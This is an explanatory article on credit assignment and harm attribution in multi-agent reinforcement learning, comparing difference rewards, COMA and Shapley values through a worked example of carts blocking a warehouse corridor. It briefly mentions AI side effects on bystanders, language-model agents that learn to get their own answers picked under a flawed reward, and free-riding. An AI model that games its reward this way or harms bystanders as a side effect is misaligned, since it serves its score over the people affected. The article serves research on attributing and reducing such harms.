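# Difference rewards and Shapley values as tools for attributing an AI agent's side effects

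## What does it mean to attribute an effect to one agent among several?

When several agents act at once, attribution means working out how much of a result is due to each of them. Researchers who train teams of artificial agents call their version of this problem credit assignment, where the result is measured for the whole group and the task is to find each member's contribution. Two well-known tools for this are the difference reward and the Shapley value. The difference reward compares the group's score with the score it would have had if one agent had taken some default action instead. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over all the orders in which the group could have formed. It is less clear whether these tools also work for damage, particularly damage that an AI agent causes as a side effect in a place it shares with people and other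 machines. That depends a good deal on the purpose of the attribution.

### Agents, teams and a single score

The basic terms come from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) defines them in the usual way (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning). An agent is whatever learns and acts, such as a robot or a video game character. It observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number rating the outcome against the task. Its policy, the rule it acts by, gives the probability of each action in each state. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

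Assigning credit for an outcome is a problem even with only one agent. A chess program that gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end receives no direct information about which of its moves won the game. With several agents, we also have to work out which agent's actions produced the result.

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) describes the standard cooperative setup. At every step, all the agents act at the same time, each choosing its action using only its own observations, and the team receives one joint reward. This is the global reward, written G.

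Maisonhaute and colleagues give a small example of what goes wrong. Two agents collect resources on a grid, and each resource collected adds 1 to G. Agent A sees a resource and walks away from it, which is a mistake. In the same step, agent B picks one up elsewhere. Both agents receive the G of +1, so A's learning algorithm may make walking away from resources a little more likely.

This gets worse as the team grows. Yang and Liu, in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), split the variance of an agent's learning signal (how much the signal jumps about from one trial to the next) into a part from the agent's own experimenting and a part from everyone else's. For a team of N agents:

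variance ≈ σ²(self) + (N − 1) · σ²(others)

If the two σ² terms are equal, then in a team of 100 agents, 99% of the noise in each agent's signal comes from the other 99 agents.

In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) study teams of large language models that share one reward. They note that giving every agent the shared score G pushes each one, on average, in the direction that improves the team. But each update also reflects the other agents' luck. A's undeserved rewards would average out over enough repetitions, which helps an engineer who can run a million simulated episodes but not someone asking who caused the damage in a single incident.

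A long record of scores alone does not help either. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that two systems can have identical policies and identical distributions of reward even though the first agent's action affects the reward in only one of them. For example, suppose two agents each toss a fair coin. In one system, the team scores 1 when the first agent's coin lands heads; in the other, it scores 1 when the second agent's coin does. The scores have the same distribution in both systems, so telling the systems apart requires a record of the tosses as well.

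### Side effects and impact penalties

A *side effect* here is a change that an agent makes to its environment, that its task did not call for, and that others may mind. In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a cleaning robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but rooms also contain lamps, cables and cats, and listing everything the robot could harm is impractical.

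Hence the idea of penalising change in general. An impact penalty is a deduction from the agent's reward for moving the world away from some baseline, a state of the world that serves as the point of comparison. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r − β · d

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state deviates from the baseline, and β sets how heavily deviation counts. The choice of baseline turns out to matter a lot (the state at the start and the state had the robot done nothing are two candidates), but the basic mechanism is simple.

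Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with an omelette. A robot can avoid breaking the vase by taking slightly longer to cross the room, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A good penalty should prevent the broken vase and allow the broken eggs. To use invented numbers, if the detour loses 2 points of task reward and a broken vase counts as a deviation of 1, any penalty weight β above 2 makes the detour the better choice. If the omelette is worth 50 points and its broken eggs count as a deviation of 2, cooking is still worthwhile for any β below 25. A β of 10 therefore gives the desired behaviour in both cases.

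The people who mind a side effect often had no say in the task. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies AI assistants that help one user in a space where other people also live or work. It calls these other people bystanders, meaning those whom the system affects without their consent. More broadly, bystanders are any people or agents whom an AI affects and who share neither its goal nor its training. In the paper's simulated grid worlds, the assistant reduced a bystander's ability to act in between 27% and 96% of the randomly generated layouts, depending heavily on its objective and abilities. The percentages are weak evidence about real homes because the worlds are so simple, but they show that the effect can occur without malice or a rare accident.

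### The blocked corridor

In the vase case there is only one robot, so the breakage is clearly its doing. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a harder case, in which robots carry large shelves around a warehouse. Each robot is good at its job and does no harm when it works alone, but when several take their shelves through a narrow corridor at once, they block the way for people who need to use it. The robots start with no information about this side effect and receive only a joint penalty, a single number for what they did together.

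A simplified version is enough to work through the methods. Two or more carts in a corridor block it, causing a harm of 12. With one cart or none, people can get past and the harm is 0. The unit doesn't matter, but it could be minutes of somebody's time. In a team's global reward, the harm of 12 would count as −12.

Attribution methods require a value for the harm from every subset of the carts, including subsets that never occurred. The harm assumed for a subset S is called its coalition value, written v(S). Here are all the coalition values for a warehouse with two carts and for one with three.

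| Carts in the corridor (S) | v(S), two carts | v(S), three carts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| cart 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cart 2 | 0 | 0 |
| cart 3 | – | 0 |
| carts 1 and 2 | 12 | 12 |
| carts 1 and 3 | – | 12 |
| carts 2 and 3 | – | 12 |
| carts 1, 2 and 3 | – | 12 |

The sharp threshold is a simplification, since a third cart in a real corridor would probably make matters somewhat worse, but it makes two awkward features easy to see. When two carts are in the corridor, either could have prevented all of the harm by staying out, but when there are three, no cart could have prevented any of it alone.

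Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the harm done by any group of agents is the sum of fixed individual harms only when the agents do not interact. In the corridor, a cart by itself does no harm, so its individual harm would have to be 0. Two carts together should then do 0 + 0 = 0, but they do 12. This harm comes from the combination, so dividing it among the carts requires some further principle.

### Teaching, predicting, dividing responsibility

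Suppose somebody produces a number for cart 1 anyway. What is it for?

The number might be used for teaching. It then goes into cart 1's learning algorithm, and the only test is whether cart 1 comes to behave better. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that an engineer can subtract from G any quantity that does not depend on the agent's own action, and the average direction of learning stays the same, though a poor choice adds noise. So the engineer could take 1,000 off cart 1's signal at every step and leave the other carts' signals alone. The signals don't have to add up to 12. They would be absurd as a statement of how much damage each cart did, but that doesn't matter for teaching.

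We might instead want an attribution to predict what a change of action would do, such as whether people will get through if cart 1 waits outside next time. Or we might want it to divide responsibility once the harm has happened, by determining who answers for these 12 minutes and in what proportion.

Statisticians distinguish predicting an effect from assigning responsibility for it. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the difference with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Before one of these women, Juanita, starts taking the drug, she faces what Dawid and Musio call a decision question, which is how likely she is to develop diabetes if she takes it and if she doesn't. Good data on people like her can in principle answer that, though it can be hard in practice. After three years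 on the drug she has diabetes, and the attribution question is whether the drug caused it. Nobody disputes that she took the drug and became ill, but the connection between the two is uncertain, and Dawid and Musio argue that data can reduce this uncertainty but cannot in general remove it. The court also treated the two questions separately. It was prepared to consider that the highest dose could cause diabetes, but held that the two test cases had not established that it did so in those women.

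The same split appears in research on artificial agents. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) explicitly aims to evaluate what agents contributed to a poor result, "ideally in a fair and interpretable manner", and not to help the agents learn. More recent work on teams of language models tries to identify the agent and the step that decisively caused a task to fail. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several steps can pass the counterfactual test for being decisive, in which case the benchmark's rule is to name the earliest. This convention may be sensible for debugging, but it does not follow from the record of what happened.

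A number that suits one of these uses can be wrong for another. Ben-Gal and Tong describe a system in which two language models each write an answer and a router picks which one to send, choosing agent 1's answer 80% of the time. A rule that rewards only the agent whose answer is sent is a fair record of who produced what. When both answers are correct, the rule gives agent 1 an average reward of 0.8, even though the system would have done just as well by sending agent 2's answer every time. When agent 1 is wrong and agent 2 is right, agent 1's presence lowers the system's average score by 0.8, but the rule gives agent 1 a reward of 0 because it never gives a negative reward. Agents trained on this rule learn to get their own answers picked.

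Shares that sum to the total can still be poor guides to prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that divide a model's output among its inputs, including SHAP, which builds on the Shapley value. It proves that for reasonably rich models, methods whose shares sum to the total, and which satisfy one further mild condition, can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a change in one input. Researchers analysing clinical trials had taken Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results, but a value near zero doesn't establish this. The theorems concern inputs that vary over a range, so they don't directly apply to a cart that is either in the corridor or out of it. The underlying problem looks general, though, because a method can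 make shares add up without getting the effect of a change right. The paper recommends deciding what one wants to know and then running the model again with the input changed.

Comparing outcomes with and without one agent's action can also attribute too little to that agent. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone gets there first. Her throw caused the bottle to shatter, but as *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) points out, changing her throw alone would not have saved it. The three carts in the corridor are in a similar position, because people still can't get past if any one of them is removed. "No difference" correctly predicts the effect of moving cart 1, but as an answer to who is responsible, it assigns nothing to any of the three carts and leaves 12 minutes of harm unattributed.

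### What team methods take for granted

Credit assignment methods were developed for teams, and they rely on assumptions that hold well enough within a team. Amato's introduction omits self-interested agents and coordination with humans for brevity, but side effects on bystanders tend to occur in those settings, where the assumptions may not hold.

- There is one agreed score. For Amato this is what makes a problem cooperative, and recent work that trains language models as a team keeps it: each model's whole response counts as an action, and all the models share one reward. The habit persists even in research on ad hoc teamwork, where an agent has to work with partners it has never met. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that the vast majority of that work still gives everyone the same reward, although people in real settings pursue a range of goals. In the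 corridor, the company that runs the carts and the worker who is stuck behind them would both have to accept the figure of 12.

- The list of members is known. Amato's formal model begins with a finite set of agents, and the table above has a row for every combination of them. An unlisted cart would make the table wrong in ways that nobody could see from the table.

- Somebody can observe the members' actions, or simulate them. Yang and Liu remark that difference rewards require access to the reward function or to a simulator. If all three carts were in the corridor on the day, then only the last row of the table describes something that happened, and the other seven have to come from a model of the corridor.

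- The members train together. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, explains the most common arrangement: during training the learning algorithm may use information that no agent will have later, such as the other agents' policies or a joint estimate of how well the team is doing, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. This presupposes a developer who controls all of the agents. The developer of cart 1 may have no access to the software in cart 2, and certainly has none to the policy of the worker waiting to get past.

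## How do difference rewards and COMA isolate one agent's contribution?

To write the difference reward as a formula, hold everybody's action fixed except agent i's. If a stands for the full list of actions, a₋ᵢ for the list without agent i's, and c for the default action, then

Dᵢ(a) = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, c)

In the corridor, the obvious default is to stay out. With two carts inside, G is −12. If cart 1 had stayed out, G would have been 0, so D₁ = −12 − 0 = −12, and the same calculation gives D₂ = −12. Each cart is penalized for the whole harm, so the penalties total 24 for a harm of 12. With three carts inside, G is also −12, and it would still be −12 if cart 1 had stayed out, so D₁ = −12 − (−12) = 0. Carts 2 and 3 also get 0, so no cart is penalized for the harm.

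These charges would make a very odd invoice, but for teaching, the difference reward has a useful property: it is factored, meaning that agent i's reward rises when, and only when, its own change of action raises G. The proof takes two lines. Suppose agent i switches from action x to action y while the others carry on as before:

Dᵢ(a₋ᵢ, y) − Dᵢ(a₋ᵢ, x) = [G(a₋ᵢ, y) − G(a₋ᵢ, c)] − [G(a₋ᵢ, x) − G(a₋ᵢ, c)]

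= G(a₋ᵢ, y) − G(a₋ᵢ, x)

The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so it cancels when we compare its actions, whatever the default c. Suppose the default is to enter the corridor instead. With cart 2 inside, cart 1 now gets 0 for entering and +12 for staying out, rather than −12 and 0. It still gains 12 by staying out, so it learns the same behaviour, but its penalty for blocking the corridor has dropped from 12 to 0. This doesn't matter for training the carts, but it does matter if D is used to measure harm. In an impact penalty, where the baseline serves as the default, the choice can also change the behaviour.

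Factoredness also doesn't guarantee the best joint outcome. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, define it for one agent changing at a time. When every agent in a factored system is doing as well as it can given the others, G is at a critical point, which may be only a local maximum. Suppose that G also gains 1 for each cart that uses the corridor. With all three inside, G is 3 − 12 = −9. If one cart backs out, people still can't get past, and G falls to 2 − 12 = −10, so the difference reward favours staying. A single cart in the corridor would give G = 1, but getting there takes two carts leaving, and the first to leave lowers G. Wolpert and Tumer's inference that a factored system cannot suffer a tragedy of the commons is right in the sense that no cart ever profits at the group's expense, but three carts can still block the corridor indefinitely.

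### Learnability

Giving every agent G itself is also factored, trivially. The trouble is the noise from everybody else. Wolpert and Tumer measure this with what they call learnability:

learnability = (how strongly the agent's reward responds to its own behaviour) / (how strongly it responds to everyone else's)

Formally, it is the ratio of the lengths of two gradients. A gradient is the list of rates at which the reward changes as each input changes. The inverse of this ratio is called the opacity.

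Suppose 100 robots collect parcels and G is the total number collected. One more parcel from any robot adds 1 to G, so the gradient of G with respect to a robot's own parcels has length 1, and the gradient with respect to the other 99 robots' parcels has length √99, or about 10. The learnability of G is therefore about 0.1 and its opacity about 10. If each robot instead receives a difference reward whose default is to collect nothing, the other robots' parcels cancel and its reward is its own count. The opacity is then 0 and the learnability is infinite.

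The contributions separate this cleanly only because the robots don't interact. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that, in general, rewards cannot be both factored and infinitely learnable for every agent in a group. In the three-cart corridor, cart 1's entry matters only when exactly one of the other two is inside. If each of those enters half the time, this happens half the time, and entering lowers cart 1's reward by 6 on average. If each enters 99% of the time, the average reduction is about 0.24. So a cart that learns alongside carts that almost always block the corridor gets almost no signal that blocking is bad.

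### The Wonderful Life and Aristocrat utilities

Wolpert and Tumer called their version of the difference reward the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Their earlier paper *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* compares this utility to the change in G if the agent "had never existed".

The comparison with the film needs care when events unfold over time. Parkes (2004), in *On Learnable Mechanism Design*, explains that replacing the agent's own actions may not be enough, because an early action can change what another agent believes and does in a later round. The subtracted term would then still depend on agent i's behaviour, and the proof above would fail. The remedy is to set everything the agent's behaviour influences, called its effect set, to fixed values, including other agents' later states. The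 resulting history may be one that could not have happened. Wolpert and Tumer call this a "crucial strength", since an engineer can compute the reward without knowing how events would have unfolded. For attribution it looks more like a weakness, because the reward no longer compares what happened with what would have happened without the agent.

The Aristocrat Utility replaces the single default with an average over everything the agent might have done, weighted by how likely the agent was to do it:

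AUᵢ(a) = G(a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) · G(a₋ᵢ, a′)

Here πᵢ(a′) is the probability that agent i takes action a′, and the sum runs over all its actions. In the theory, this is the most learnable difference reward. It is also circular, because the reward depends on the policy that the agent learns from it.

The two-cart corridor shows what goes wrong. Cart 2 is inside, and cart 1 enters with probability p, so the average being subtracted is −12p. Cart 1 gets −12(1 − p) for entering and +12p for staying out. At p = 0.5 these are −6 and +6, and at p = 0.9 they are −1.2 and +10.8, so whatever the cart has recorded about the value of each action goes out of date as its habits change. Worse, its average reward is

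p · [−12(1 − p)] + (1 − p) · 12p = 0

for every p. A cart that simply looked for the policy with the highest average reward would find them all equally good. Most early work therefore used a fixed default.

### Sixty people and a bar

Wolpert and Tumer used a version of the El Farol bar problem to test which fixed default works best. The problem concerns attendance at a bar that is dull when empty and unpleasant when packed. In their main experiment, 60 agents each picked one of seven nights every week. A night with y people was worth y · e^(−y/3), which peaks at three people, and G was the sum over the seven nights. Each agent kept a running estimate of its reward for each night, giving more weight to recent weeks, and mostly picked the nights with the highest estimates.

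Under this formula, the best week has three people on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh, which gives a G of about 6.6. An even spread gives only about 3.5. If each agent cared only about its own enjoyment, say an equal share of the night's value, anyone in the crowd of 42 would gain by moving to a quiet night, and the arrangement would not last. Under a difference reward whose default is to stay at home, an agent that moves from the crowd to a night with three people earns about −0.05, because the fourth person slightly lowers that night's value. An agent that stays in the crowd earns almost exactly 0, so the 42 stay where they are.

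Wolpert and Tumer compared three defaults with the shared reward, averaging over 100 runs:

| Reward | What the default means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward, null default | stay at home all week | converged to quite good performance |
| Difference reward, all-nights default | attend every night | converged poorly |
| Difference reward, average default | one-seventh of a visit each night | converged rapidly to the optimum |
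| Shared reward G | none | converged poorly |

All four rewards are factored, so the differences come from learnability. A companion paper, *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, again used 60 agents, averaged results over 20 runs, and varied the number of nights each agent attended from one to six. The average default did well throughout. The all-nights default did badly when agents attended only a few nights, but caught up when they attended six, which is close to attending every night. The shared reward did poorly in every version.

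The average default, which performed best, is an action nobody could take, because an agent can't attend one seventh of a night. That is fine for teaching, but it would be a strange standard for judging what an agent ought to have done, and I doubt anyone would propose it for people. The null default is easier to interpret. It is also easier to compute, because an agent needs to know only the attendance on the night it went, while the average default requires the attendance on all seven nights.

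### A price for being there

Economists use a very similar formula for self-interested people whose preferences are private. Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, everyone reports how much they value each possible outcome, the organiser picks the outcome with the highest total reported value, and each participant pays for the effect of their presence on everyone else.

Suppose three people value a painting at 10, 7 and 4, and the first wins it. Without her, the second would have won it and gained 7, so her presence costs the others 7, and she pays that amount. Her net gain is 10 − 7 = 3, which is the total value with her (10) minus the total value without her (7). This is a difference reward with absence as the default. The losers pay nothing, because the first person would get the painting with or without them. Each bidder does best by reporting her value honestly, because a report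 can raise her net gain only if it also raises the total value.

Parkes shows that the Wonderful Life Utility with a null default gives the same equilibrium outcome as VCG when agents act only by reporting their preferences and G is the sum of their individual values. But an engineer who uses difference rewards knows G and can write each agent's reward directly, while a VCG organiser has to elicit people's values first and can influence them only through the outcome and the payments.

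In the corridor, a VCG-style toll would charge each of two carts 12 and each of three carts nothing. The payments need not add up to the harm, because they are meant to make each party take account of its effect on the others. The economists' usual choice also may not be the best one for agents that learn by trial and error. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, report that their newer utilities did substantially better than perhaps the most natural version of "endogenizing externalities", the economists' name for making people bear the costs they impose on others.

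### COMA

A difference reward needs a default action and, often, a fresh simulation for each agent. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent, to avoid both requirements. COMA uses actors, which are the agents' policies, and a critic, which is a neural network that estimates future reward.

COMA uses a single central critic, Q(s, a), which estimates the team's total future reward when the agents take joint action a in state s. The critic learns from the team's actual experience. It can use the full state of the world because the agents need it only during training.

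Next, COMA uses the critic to work out an advantage for each agent, which is the number that goes into that agent's learning:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) · Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′))

COMA's advantage is the Aristocrat Utility with the critic's estimate in place of G. *COSAC* (2026), a paper on agents that act in sequence, describes COMA as a working form of that utility. COMA uses the agent's own average behaviour as the baseline, so it needs no default action.

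Foerster and colleagues feed the other agents' actions into the critic as inputs and have it output one value for each of agent i's own actions, so one pass through the network supplies every term in the sum. With five agents and ten actions each, this critic needs only ten outputs, while a critic with a separate output for every joint action would need 100,000.

That leaves the circularity. COMA changes a policy by policy gradient: it makes each action more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. Call the subtracted sum the baseline, b. Its average contribution to the update is

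−Σ πᵢ(a) · ∇log πᵢ(a) · b = −b · Σ ∇πᵢ(a) = −b · ∇1 = 0

where ∇ means the change as the policy's parameters vary and the sums run over agent i's actions. The first step uses the fact that π · ∇log π equals ∇π, and takes b outside the sum because b doesn't depend on the action that agent i actually took. The probabilities always add up to 1, so when some rise others must fall by the same total, and the changes cancel. The baseline may drift as the policy changes, but at any given update it reduces the noise without altering the average direction. Foerster and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about the critic and the speed of learning, the method converges to a local optimum.

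As a measure of blame, COMA would favour agents that do harm repeatedly, because it compares each agent's action with that agent's usual behaviour. The more reliably a cart does harm, the smaller its penalty for each instance. In the corridor with two carts, COMA gives cart 1 an advantage of −12(1 − p) for entering, which shrinks in size as p grows and reaches 0 when the cart always blocks the corridor (p = 1). Learning still works, provided that the cart sometimes tries staying out.

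### From StarCraft to harder tests

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with one agent controlling each unit and seeing only as far as its weapons could reach. StarCraft couldn't be rewound and replayed exactly, which ruled out difference rewards by re-simulation. These are the average win rates, in per cent:

| Battle | COMA | Central critic, ordinary baseline | Better of two independent learners | Hand-written rule |
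|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87 | 83 | 56 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 81 | 71 | 63 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 82 | 76 | 57 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 47 | 39 | 27 | 63 |

The second column of results is the relevant comparison for COMA. The method in that column also had a central critic, but its baseline was an estimate of how good the overall situation was, the same for every agent. The counterfactual baseline therefore added about 4 to 10 percentage points, though the error ranges overlap in some battles. In the hardest battle, a simple rule (run into range, then all shoot the same enemy) beat every learning method in the table.

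COMA has not performed especially well in later benchmarks. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, compared nine algorithms, including COMA, on 25 tasks and released two new test environments in which rewards are rare. In one, warehouse robots earn a reward only when they complete a delivery. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks*, built on that work by testing eleven algorithms on harder tasks, and found that COMA had "one of the lowest performances overall". On seven food-gathering tasks, it never averaged more than 0.03, while the best algorithm for each task scored between 0.08 and 0.98. On a cooking task in a cramped kitchen, COMA scored 0.2, while MAA2C, which has a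 central critic but no baseline specific to each agent, scored 287. COMA was competitive on a task with frequent rewards, in which agents spread out to cover landmarks.

Rare rewards may explain part of this. If the team has never delivered a shelf, the critic has no evidence that one action is better than another, so the advantages are all close to zero. Foerster and colleagues had found that exploration, rather than the central critic, limited larger teams. But MAA2C often worked despite the same rare rewards, so they can't be the whole explanation. Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran COMA on default settings, although they report that tuning made no significant difference in preliminary tests.

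COMA has more trouble when the team's membership changes. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced a related method, MA-POCA, which matched or slightly outperformed COMA on standard tasks and clearly outperformed it on tasks where agents die or appear partway through.

COMA's baseline has another limitation, which matters more for attribution than for scores. According to *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026), the baseline measures an agent's contribution accurately only if the agent has tried each of its actions often enough in the state concerned. If cart 1 has hardly ever stayed out of the corridor when cart 2 was inside, the critic's estimate for that case is an extrapolation, and any error in it affects how much blame cart 1 receives.

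### Teams of language models

The state of a team of language models is sometimes just the text they have produced so far, known as the trace. An engineer can then run the counterfactual by saving the trace, changing one message and letting the team continue from there. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) argues that in such systems engineers can carry out the comparison that COMA could only estimate, including everything that follows from the changed action.

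The obstacle to using these counterfactual methods with teams of language models is the amount of computation they require. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes a method called C3, which estimates how the team would have done if a given message had been absent or different, and gives more credit to the messages that mattered most. Of the methods the survey retained, only C3 explicitly does this for individual messages, and the computation it requires grows with the length of the trace and the number of messages. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) addresses free-riding, where one model relies on another's work and receives the same shared reward. It describes naive counterfactuals as requiring too much computation for long outputs, and uses less demanding baselines,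 adapted to each model's role, that can often be computed from text the team has already generated.

Other work changes how the credit is used or what receives it. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), a method called CREDIT constructs situations that look identical to an agent but differ in some hidden fact. It replays the whole process with and without the agent's request for information, and uses the resulting credit to choose the agent's next prompt. *CASI* (2026) assigns credit to individual document searches and averages over many combinations of them, as the Shapley value does, instead of relying on a single removal.

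Rerunning the team also changes what the number means. In the corridor calculation, cart 2 stays put while we move cart 1. But when a team of language models continues from an edited trace, the later models react to the edit. If a second model corrects the first one's error, the final answer is the same with or without the error, so the first model's measured contribution to the damage is zero.

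## How does the Shapley value divide a joint result?

The difference reward attributes a total of 24 minutes to two carts for a harm of 12 minutes, and nothing to three carts, because it compares the full group only with the group minus one member. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, also accounts for smaller groups. If the agents arrived one at a time, each arrival would change the total harm by some amount. An agent's Shapley value is the average harm its arrival adds, taken over all possible orders of arrival.

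For a group N of n agents, agent i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out agent i, |S| is the number of agents in S, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. For each group, we work out how much the harm rises when agent i joins, and weight that by the fraction of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before agent i. The n agents can arrive in n! orders, and in |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! of these the members of S come first, then agent i, then everybody else.

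Two carts can arrive in two orders. Whichever cart arrives second raises the harm from 0 to 12, and each cart is second in one of the orders, so each gets 6. With three carts, the second arrival again adds all the harm and the third adds nothing. Each cart is second in two of the six orders, so each gets 12 × 2/6 = 4.

| Rule | Each of two carts | Total | Each of three carts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
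| Remove one cart at a time | 12 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 6 | 12 | 4 | 12 |

The shares can also be unequal. Suppose there are three carts and cart 1 is wide enough to block the corridor by itself. Cart 1 adds 12 whenever it arrives first or second, which happens in four of the six orders, so its share is 8. Cart 2 adds 12 only when it arrives second, after cart 3, so its share is 2, and cart 3's is also 2. Removing any one cart still changes nothing, so the difference reward is 0 for all three carts and does not show that cart 1 is much more dangerous than the others.

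*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) uses the Shapley value to handle this kind of redundancy. The players are a language model's attempts at the same problem. When some attempts follow the same line of reasoning, removing one loses nothing because the others remain, but the Shapley value divides the credit equally among them.

### Four axioms, applied to harm

The usual defence of averaging over orders of arrival, most of which never happened, is a theorem. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives its common form, which is that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, null player and additivity.

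The proof starts with the simplest kind of joint harm, an amount k that occurs only when every member of some group C is present. Under the null player axiom, outsiders get nothing. Under symmetry the members get equal shares, and under efficiency those shares add up to k, so each member gets k/|C|. Any table of coalition values is a sum of these simple harms, some of them possibly negative, so by additivity each player's total share is the sum of its shares of the simple harms. In the ordinary three-cart corridor, each of the three pairs has a simple harm of 12. These add up to 36 when all three carts are inside, but the total harm is 12, so the trio's simple harm must be −24. Cart 1 belongs to two pairs and to the trio, so its share is 12/2 + 12/2 − 24/3 = 4.

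The axioms come from thinking about how to divide something people want. They need a second look when the thing to divide is damage.

**Efficiency** makes the shares add up exactly to the total. This suits a profit, since somebody has to receive all the money. Compensation is similar, since people who lost 12 minutes are owed for 12. But efficiency also assumes that all the harm belongs to the agents on the list. If people would have lost 3 of those minutes with no carts around, we have to set the value of the empty group to 3, and the shares then add up to 9. If the corridor is too narrow because of a bad design, the carts are still assigned the designer's part of the harm, because the designer isn't on the list. Moral blame may not even be a fixed quantity, since two people who do something terrible together could each be fully to blame.

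**Symmetry** gives equal shares to agents that add the same amount to every group they could join. That is reasonable for business partners sharing a gain, but when agents cause harm, it also matters what they knew and who came first. If cart 2 detected that cart 1 was already inside and drove in anyway, each cart would still get 6, because the coalition values are the same for both. Variants that take order into account have to give up symmetry.

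The **null player** condition assigns nothing to an agent that adds nothing to any group. This seems at least as compelling for harm as for profit, because a cart that spent the day in another building gets no share of the damage. A cart that drove recklessly but happened to hit nothing also gets no share, so the condition is right for dividing damage but wrong for judging conduct. The condition is strict. No cart in the three-cart corridor made a difference on the day, but each would have made a difference if only one other cart had been there, so none of them is a null player.

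**Additivity** means that shares of separate results can be summed. If the carts delay people and also scratch a wall, each cart's share of the combined harm is its share of the delay plus its share of the damage. This is useful in business because partners get the same amounts whether they divide profits monthly or yearly. For harm, additivity rules out some practices that people find reasonable, such as excusing anyone whose share is trivial and passing the amount on to the others, because a hundred trivial shares can add up to a serious one.

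Efficiency and symmetry seem to lose the most justification when the joint result is a harm instead of a profit. Efficiency is also the axiom that researchers have tried dropping. One result is the Banzhaf index, which averages what an agent adds to each group it could join, counting every group equally. With three carts, cart 1 could join four groups. It adds 12 to the harm in two of them, so its index is 6. The three carts' indices add up to 18, although the harm is 12.

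### The cost of considering every group

An exact calculation needs a value for every group, and n agents form 2ⁿ groups, counting the empty one. Three carts require 8 values, ten require 1,024 and twenty require 1,048,576. If simulating each group took one minute, twenty carts would take about two years.

It would be convenient if the easy cases were enough. *CASI* proves that with four or more players they generally aren't. The value of each player alone, the value of the full group, and the value of the full group minus each player do not settle the Shapley shares. The proof changes the value of one middle-sized group and leaves the rest alone. For example, take four carts and raise the harm done by carts 1 and 2 as a pair by 12. Their shares each rise by 1, and those of carts 3 and 4 each fall by 1, although none of the easy measurements has changed. (If a player adds the same amount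 to every group, a single measurement of that player is enough.)

How much this matters in practice depends on how accurate the coalition values are. *CASI* studies a model that writes five search queries at a time to find advertisements, so an exact calculation needs 31 evaluations, compared with 6 for removing one query at a time. Its experiments compared several credit rules with Shapley values from replayed advertising auctions, using a measure on which 1 means that two sets of shares are in the same proportions. The exact calculation scored 0.42, testing each query alone scored 0.39, and removing one query at a time scored about 0.23. Those scores depended on the program used to estimate coalition values, and with another estimator the exact calculation did no better than testing each query alone.

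The usual way to reduce the cost is to sample some orders at random and average over those. If an arrival adds between 0 and r, and we sample M orders, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Mε² / r²)

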